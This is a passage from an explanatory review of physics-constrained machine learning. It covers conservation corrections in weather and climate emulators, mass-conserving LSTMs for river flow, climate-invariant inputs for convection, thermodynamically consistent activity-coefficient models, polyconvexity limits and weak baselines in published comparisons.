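- Scaling all rainfall by one factor makes the global water budget balance.
- Scaling all temperatures by one factor makes the global energy budget balance.

For example, if 100 units of water evaporate and the water held in the air rises by 2, then 98 units must fall as rain. If the network predicts 95, the correction multiplies rainfall everywhere by 98/95, or about 1.03.

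Over 15-day forecasts, the corrections reduced the error in the mass of dry air by 80–95%. The water budget imbalance fell from about a billion kilograms to between ten and a few thousand kilograms, and the energy budget imbalance fell from around 10¹⁶ watts to 10⁹.

Forecasts improved too, most of all for rain. The unconstrained model scored worse than the leading conventional forecast, by about 20% for the first two days. The constrained model was slightly worse than the conventional forecast for three days and then 5–7% better. The unconstrained model had predicted drizzle in deserts. Sha and colleagues explain that such drizzle makes total global rainfall too high, so the correction scales down rain everywhere, including where the prediction was right. This increases the training error, and the network learns to avoid drizzle. Errors in pressure, temperature and wind also fell, mostly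 after day four. The constrained forecasts still lost fine detail over time, as the unconstrained ones did.

But the unconstrained version was stable for all 15 days, so enforcing conservation did not prevent a collapse. The unconstrained version's conservation violations stayed at roughly the level found in its training data, and its error in the mass of dry air was only about 0.002% of the total. Enforcing conservation did improve the forecast, at least partly through its effect on training.

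Some neural networks become unstable in long climate simulations, but others do not. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) cites a 1,000-year run of the model DLESyM with near-zero global drift. A stable run alone doesn't show whether a conservation law was responsible, so it is more useful to compare runs of the same model with and without the law enforced. *WIND* (2026) describes a weather model that can hold the mass of dry air constant without retraining. It did so throughout a four-year simulation, with no loss of accuracy in short forecasts.

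Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, made a more detailed comparison using ACE2, a climate model that corrects its dry-air mass, water budget and negative values at every step. They trained copies of it further, some with the corrections and some without. Over three days, the average pressure of dry air drifted by up to 0.06 pascals with the corrections and by up to 1,332 pascals without them, more than 1% of atmospheric pressure. Without the corrections, the model also predicted negative rainfall over a third of the globe. ACE2 was originally trained with the corrections, which may explain why it drifted so much more without them than the unconstrained FuXi did.

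Yet the effect on accuracy was small. With the corrections, temperature errors were about 1% lower after one day and 0.7% lower after three, but rainfall errors were 2.5% higher over 10 days and 1.8% higher over 30. The corrections prevented unphysical totals, but no run diverged even without them, so these tests do not show whether they prevent divergence. Thirty days is also too short to show what would happen over decades.

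A forecast can also have correct global totals but be wrong locally. For example, it could balance the water budget while putting the Amazon's rain over the Sahara. Conservation doesn't guarantee the right response to a change in conditions either. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) found that a related model, ACE, got the immediate response to four times as much carbon dioxide wrong, despite constraints on water and dry air.

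### When the correction hides the error

An exact correction can also hide a model that is getting worse. In *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026) fine-tuned a climate model with the rainfall correction described above. The corrected output balanced the water budget almost perfectly throughout, but the network's uncorrected predictions of global rainfall went from 4% too low to 20% too low, and the average correction grew from 2.4% to 24%.

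The cause was that training measured the error only after the correction. If the network halves its rainfall everywhere, the correction factor doubles and the corrected forecast stays the same. The training error therefore does not depend on the network's total rainfall, and nothing stops that total from drifting. Chapman and colleagues fixed this by measuring the error before the correction and penalising the imbalance. The correction fell below 1% within one pass through the training data. In a separate test, either change alone prevented the drift.

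They did not show that the corrected forecasts had become worse. The global rainfall total was still accurate because the correction calculated it from evaporation and the water held in the air. But scaling rainfall by a single factor cannot fix errors in where the rain falls, and a balanced budget is no longer evidence that the network has learned the law. They recommend recording the network's raw output and the size of the correction. ACE2 could have the same problem because it applies the same rainfall correction before measuring its training error. Its published results include neither the raw output nor the size of the correction.

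A network can also come to depend on its correction. When Zhang and colleagues switched the corrections off, the copies of ACE2 trained with them had 60% larger rainfall errors after one day than the copies trained without them. The researchers had predicted that this gap would grow, but after 10 and 30 days the copies trained with corrections had 13–16% smaller rainfall errors. Only rainfall showed this reversal. At 10 days, those copies still had about 10% larger errors in temperature and in the height of pressure surfaces.

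The dependence was much stronger in their second system, a simulation of heat flow with a projection that keeps the total constant. When the projection was removed, networks trained with it had errors 27 times as large as those of networks trained without it. This result is a reason to be cautious about removing a projection layer after training to save time, which Golder and colleagues suggest when its corrections are tiny.

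A model can be trained not to depend on the correction. Zhang and colleagues retrained ACE2 with a small extra penalty on errors in its uncorrected rainfall. With the corrections off, its three-day rainfall error had been 4.9% higher than that of the copies trained without corrections, and after retraining it was 4.4% lower. Retraining also improved its one-day rainfall forecasts by 0.7% with the corrections on.

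## Do models that obey known laws predict better with little data or in new conditions?

Many researchers build laws into a model because they expect it to need less data and to stay accurate in conditions the data do not cover. This is reasonable because a true law rules out wrong functions. In AI-Hilbert's search for Kepler's third law, for example, five axioms replaced 71 data points. How much a law helps a neural network depends on how many wrong functions it rules out, whether it holds for the system and the measurements, and whether the network would have learned the law from the data anyway.

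### How a law can replace data

Suppose a share a of the rain in a valley runs off into the river and a share b evaporates. If the water goes nowhere else, a + b = 1. If we measure each share n times, with a typical error of 0.2 per measurement, averaging the measurements of a leaves an error of about 0.2/√n. By the law, 1 − b is a second, equally accurate estimate of a. Averaging the two estimates divides the error by √2, as doubling the number of measurements would.

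The law may also be slightly false. Suppose 5% of the rain seeps into a deep aquifer that nobody knows about, so that a + b = 0.95. The estimate 1 − b is then 0.05 too high on average, and the combined estimate is 0.025 too high, no matter how many measurements there are. The table shows the typical error in a.

| Measurements of each share | Without the law | With the law, no leak | With the law, 5% leak |
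|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.075 |
| 32 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.026 |

With four measurements, even the false law helps, because it removes more error from noise than it adds through bias. With 400 measurements, the true law reduces the error by only 0.003, and the false law more than doubles it.

Outside the range of the data, a true law may not help at all. Suppose the daily rainfall P in the records never exceeds 10 mm, and half of it always evaporates. Two models of the runoff Q and the evaporation E fit these records perfectly:

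- Model A: Q = P/2 and E = P/2 for any rainfall.
- Model B: the same up to 10 mm, but above that E = 5 and Q = P − 5.

Both models conserve water, since Q + E = P every day. But for a storm of 100 mm, model A predicts 50 mm of runoff and model B predicts 95 mm. We need another law to choose between them. Evaporation takes energy, and if the available sunshine can evaporate only 5 mm a day, model A's prediction is impossible.

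### River flow

Li and Zhao (2024), in *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, tested whether making a model conserve water improves its predictions of daily river flow in 531 United States basins. They compared three models, each trained separately for every basin. The first was an ordinary LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the weather day by day and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. The second was a mass-conserving LSTM, in which those numbers are amounts of water. It divides each day's rain among them in shares that add up to 1 and subtracts whatever flows out. The two networks had almost the same number of parameters. The third, EXP-HYDRO, is a conventional model with a store for snow, a store for other water, and fixed formulas for the flows between them.

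The table shows the median score on 15 later years. The score combines correlation, average flow and variability, and a perfect prediction scores 1.

| Years of training data | Ordinary LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | EXP-HYDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.457 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.493 | 0.580 | 0.605 |
| 6 | 0.606 | 0.633 | 0.626 |
| 15 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.631 |

With one year of data, the model with the most built-in physics did best and the ordinary LSTM was almost useless. After 15 years, the two networks were equally good, and EXP-HYDRO had fallen behind because its fixed formulas limit what it can learn. Conserving mass also made the results depend less on the random numbers used to start training. With one year of data, the typical spread between repeated runs was 0.146 for the ordinary LSTM and 0.044 for the mass-conserving one.

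Conservation may not explain the whole difference. During training, Li and Zhao randomly switched off parts of the ordinary LSTM, a common way to prevent overfitting, but did not do this with the mass-conserving one. The two networks also process their inputs differently.

Li and Zhao then trained the models on six unusually dry or wet years and tested them on years of the opposite kind. They compared these scores with scores from other years of the same kind as the training data.

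| Model | Trained on dry years: dry → wet test | Trained on wet years: wet → dry test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.598 → 0.446 | 0.651 → 0.538 |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.609 → 0.515 | 0.664 → 0.576 |
| EXP-HYDRO | 0.602 → 0.590 | 0.634 → 0.489 |

The mass-conserving LSTM lost less accuracy than the ordinary one, both when trained on dry years and tested on wet ones and when trained on wet years and tested on dry ones. EXP-HYDRO lost almost no accuracy going from dry to wet but lost the most going from wet to dry, so models with more physics did not always transfer better.

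According to Li and Zhao, physical constraints have offered little improvement to networks trained on many basins at once, because events that are rare in one basin may occur in another. Constraints can also reduce accuracy. In 2022, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues tested an ordinary LSTM and a mass-conserving one on extreme floods. Both remained relatively accurate compared with two conventional models, even when the training data contained no such floods, but the mass-conserving LSTM was less accurate than the ordinary one.

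Measurement errors are a possible reason. Suppose a storm drops 100 mm of rain, the gauges record only 80 mm, and 90 mm runs off. The recorded numbers then violate conservation of mass, even though the water itself obeys it. A mass-conserving network can release only the recorded 80 mm plus any water it has already stored. It can treat surplus water as evaporation, which nobody measures, but it cannot create missing water. An ordinary network can learn that the gauges read too low. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) examined this explanation using two rainfall datasets that disagree about the long-term total. The study's preprint reports that enforcing conservation appeared to reduce overall accuracy.

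Sometimes a network learns to obey a conservation law without having it enforced. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) describes an ordinary LSTM that predicts river flow from upstream runoff. Over nine years, the LSTM's total outflow matched the total runoff about as closely as the measured flow and a physical model did, so enforcing conservation could have corrected very little.

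Requiring conservation also leaves many different models as candidates. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) compares two ways of connecting the same mass-conserving units, one like a traditional river model and one like a neural network. The two approaches selected the same design in only 173 of 513 basins, but overall accuracy changed much less than the designs did.

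These models can respond very differently to new conditions. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 32 models through 37 physical tests. In one test, runoff must fall if the air warms by 3°C and the rain stays the same. In another, when a storm is made ten times as large, at least 10% of the added rain must reach the river. Many models do not report the quantities that a test needs, but AI models passed 74% of the tests that could be scored, and conventional models passed 76%. The models failed on responses to changes like these and on physical limits on stored water, rather than on the long-term water balance. Five of the seven AI models were versions of one mass-conserving network, and all five failed at least one test.

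Accuracy on past data would not have reliably revealed such problems. In a separate demonstration, Li and colleagues fitted two simple models to the same flow record. The model that conserved water scored 0.97 on a standard measure, and the one that lost 15% of its water still scored 0.93. Hydrologists call anything above 0.75 on this measure very good.

### Convection in a warmer climate

Storm clouds are too small for the grid of a typical global climate model, so the model has to approximate how they move heat and water. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues trained neural networks to do this in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019). Their data came from a simulated ocean-covered planet, with a small, detailed storm model inside every grid cell. Each network takes 304 numbers that describe a column of air and predicts 218 others, including heating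 and moistening at 30 heights.

Four conservation laws apply to each column, for energy, water, incoming sunlight and infrared radiation. In the hard-constrained version, the network predicts 214 outputs, and fixed layers calculate the other four from the laws. Another version has a penalty for violating the laws. All versions trained on 42 million samples from one simulated year, and the test samples came from the next year.

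| Model | Mean squared error | Mean squared violation of the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |
| Unconstrained network | 149 | 90 |
| Network with penalty | 151 | 38 |
| Hard-constrained network | 152 | less than 0.000000001 |

The hard constraint removed the violations and raised the error by about 2%. It could hardly have reduced the error much, because four laws leave 214 of the 218 outputs free. If the unconstrained network's error were spread evenly in all directions, a perfect correction would remove only 4/218 of the squared error, or just under 2%. The constraints did improve predictions of the column's total heating and moistening, which appears directly in the energy law, but not of its individual parts.

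*Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2020) then warmed the planet's surface by 4°C and tested the networks again. In the tropics, all of them, including the one that obeyed the four laws exactly, made extremely large errors, such as overestimating the moistening by a factor of five. The laws determine how heat and water must add up, but not how strongly convection responds to warmer air.

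The amount of water vapour that air can hold rises roughly exponentially with temperature, so the warm tropics contained humidities far above any in the training data. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour divided by the maximum the air can hold, changes much less. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, used this to change the inputs instead of constraining the outputs. They replaced three inputs with versions whose distributions stay similar as the climate warms:

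- Relative humidity replaces the amount of water vapour.
- The buoyancy of a rising plume of air replaces temperature.
- A measure of surface wind and air density replaces the heat carried by evaporation.

The training data came from an ocean planet 4°C colder than the reference climate. The table shows the mean squared errors on that planet, on one 8°C warmer, and on a cold planet with continents.

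| Model | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, new inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Network, new inputs and regularisation | 198 | 483 | 224 |

On the warm planet, the new inputs cut the network's error by about 80%, bringing it close to the error of 362 for a network trained on the warm planet itself. With the original inputs, the network beat linear regression in familiar conditions but did much worse in both new settings.

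The continents were a different kind of change, and the new inputs alone did not beat linear regression there. The best network also needed regularisation, meaning here two standard training techniques that discourage overfitting. Regularisation alone, with the original inputs, reduced the error from 1,098 to 258. The new inputs therefore helped most with the change they were designed for.

Beucler and colleagues chose the new inputs partly by testing them on a climate between the cold and warm ones, so some information about warming influenced the design. The results on the warmest planet confirmed the choice. The tests also covered only single predictions, not climate simulations in which the network's outputs affect its later inputs. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) reports that several network designs can now produce stable simulations of that kind at low resolution, but that the remaining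 errors have a similar structure across designs.

### Mixtures of liquids

A component of a liquid mixture may evaporate more or less readily than it would in an ideal mixture. Its activity coefficient γ, which equals 1 in an ideal mixture, measures this difference. Chemical engineers need these coefficients to design processes such as distillation, but measuring every possible mixture would take far too long.

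Thermodynamics links the two coefficients in a mixture of two components. If x is the fraction of molecules that belong to the first component, the Gibbs–Duhem equation requires

x · d(ln γ₁)/dx + (1 − x) · d(ln γ₂)/dx = 0

Specht, Nagda and colleagues (2024), in *HANNA*, built this equation into a neural network. HANNA does not predict the coefficients directly. It predicts a single function G, which represents the mixture's extra energy compared with an ideal one, and calculates

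ln γ₁ = G + (1 − x) · G′ and ln γ₂ = G − x · G′

where G′ is the slope of G. Differentiating these gives (1 − x) · G″ and −x · G″. Putting them into the Gibbs–Duhem equation gives x(1 − x) · G″ − (1 − x)x · G″, which is zero for any smooth G. HANNA also multiplies G by x(1 − x), so that a pure liquid has a coefficient of exactly 1. Another factor makes G zero when both components are the same substance.

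The data covered 35,012 mixtures of 2,677 substances. Specht and colleagues used 80% of the mixtures for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. They compared HANNA with UNIFAC, a leading conventional method that estimates a molecule's behaviour from the chemical groups it contains. UNIFAC could handle only 1,658 of the 3,502 test mixtures. On those, HANNA's median error in ln γ was 0.05, compared with 0.09 for UNIFAC. HANNA's error was below 0.1, a typical measurement uncertainty, for about 74% of the mixtures, compared with 54% for UNIFAC. UNIFAC had an advantage, since its developers had probably used many of the test mixtures to build it.

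However, most test mixtures combined two substances that had each appeared in HANNA's training data as part of other mixtures. Only 56 contained a substance that was absent from the training data, and UNIFAC could predict 40 of these. HANNA was again more accurate, but both methods did considerably worse than on the full test set. The 56 mixtures are also an unusual sample, since 70% contain water, which is hard to model.

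HANNA and UNIFAC differ in almost every respect, so HANNA's better results do not show that its thermodynamic constraints made it accurate. Specht and colleagues also trained a version without the constraints, and its error was nearly the same as HANNA's. Another version did much worse, but it lacked both the constraints and the part of the network that combines information about the two components. These results support a narrower conclusion than the article's claim that building in physical knowledge matters for accuracy. The constraints guaranteed consistency with almost no loss of accuracy, and the large gain came from modelling how the components interact.

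The unconstrained version partly learned the Gibbs–Duhem equation from the data, then stopped improving, perhaps because the measurements are not fully consistent. Specht and colleagues did not report how it performed with less data or on new substances, where the constraints were most likely to help. The group's *Thermodynamically consistent machine learning model for excess Gibbs energy* (2025) describes a successor that extends the consistency rules to larger mixtures. When only two components of a mixture are present, its predictions must match those for the two-component mixture.

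### Constraints stricter than the physics

A property that is hard to build into a model may follow from another that is easier to enforce. For example, a polynomial with no negative coefficients never decreases for positive x, so requiring non-negative coefficients guarantees that shape. But this requirement also excludes some functions with the right shape, such as x³/3 − x²/2 + x/2 from the section on shape constraints, which never decreases despite its negative coefficient.

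Models of elastic materials have the same problem. Such a model gives the energy stored in a piece of rubber or tissue for any deformation. Engineers usually want this energy function to be elliptic, which keeps simulations stable. No practical method builds ellipticity into a model directly, so many researchers enforce polyconvexity, which implies it. An energy function is polyconvex if we can write it as a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the matrix that describes the deformation, a second matrix that describes how areas change, and the change in volume.

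Polyconvex networks often predict well beyond their training data, but *On limitations of polyconvexity* (Klein, Ortigosa and colleagues, 2026) reports that they fit some materials too poorly to be of practical use. The paper proves that two energy functions are elliptic but not polyconvex, so requiring polyconvexity would wrongly exclude them. Some materials, such as those with a fine internal structure or damage, can also lose ellipticity, so no polyconvex model can represent them perfectly, whatever data it is trained on.

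Klein and colleagues describe several ways to relax the constraint:

- Use a different polyconvex design, since some are more flexible than others.
- Require a weaker form of convexity, or only that the energy increases with certain measures of deformation.
- Drop the requirement and add a penalty that encourages convexity near the training data.

Models that aren't required to be polyconvex need data from a wide range of deformations. They may learn ellipticity from those data, but they can't guarantee it elsewhere and often predict less well outside the training range. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend them only when a polyconvex model fails. *Towards Rapid Constitutive Model Discovery from Multi-Modal Data* (2026) similarly calls polyconvexity a convenient restriction for materials observed to be stable.

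For some constraints, we can bound the loss of accuracy in advance. Suppose the predicted severity of a wildfire must never fall as the vegetation gets drier. A model that ignores dryness satisfies this rule, because dryness never changes its prediction. The best model that obeys the rule is therefore at least as accurate as the best model that ignores dryness. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (Kriuk, 2026) proves this for a wide class of constraints on a function's shape. In a test on wildfire data, constraining certain inputs lowered a score between 0 and 1 by 0.018, while removing them lowered it by 0.043.

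The argument holds even if the rule is false, so it is useful when experts are unsure of the rule. But it compares the best possible models of each kind, and training may not find them. It also does not cover the water balance, since a model that ignores rainfall cannot satisfy Q + E = P.

### Weak baselines and missing failures

Published results may make physics-based methods look better than they are. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed articles that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. For example, some comparisons make a conventional solver look slow by having it calculate a far more accurate answer than the network does. They also found evidence that researchers often don't report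 negative results.

Their review covers comparisons with numerical solvers, so it doesn't measure how often researchers exaggerate the benefit of a constraint. But the same habits could affect the evidence about constraints. The most informative experiments change only the constraint and include a simple baseline. Without the linear regression baseline, for example, the new inputs in the climate study would have seemed sufficient for a planet with continents.

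Researchers can also reduce selective reporting by deciding in advance what would count as success. *Physics-Aware Auxiliary Losses Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization of a GNN Synthesizability Filter* (2026) does this for a network that predicts whether chemists could make a given molecule. The researchers added training terms, which are only soft constraints, for molecular complexity, strain, or both. At least one version had to improve the score on unfamiliar kinds of molecule by a statistically significant margin without lowering the score on familiar ones by more than 0.01. The researchers also committed to publishing the result even if no version helped. All three versions met the standard.
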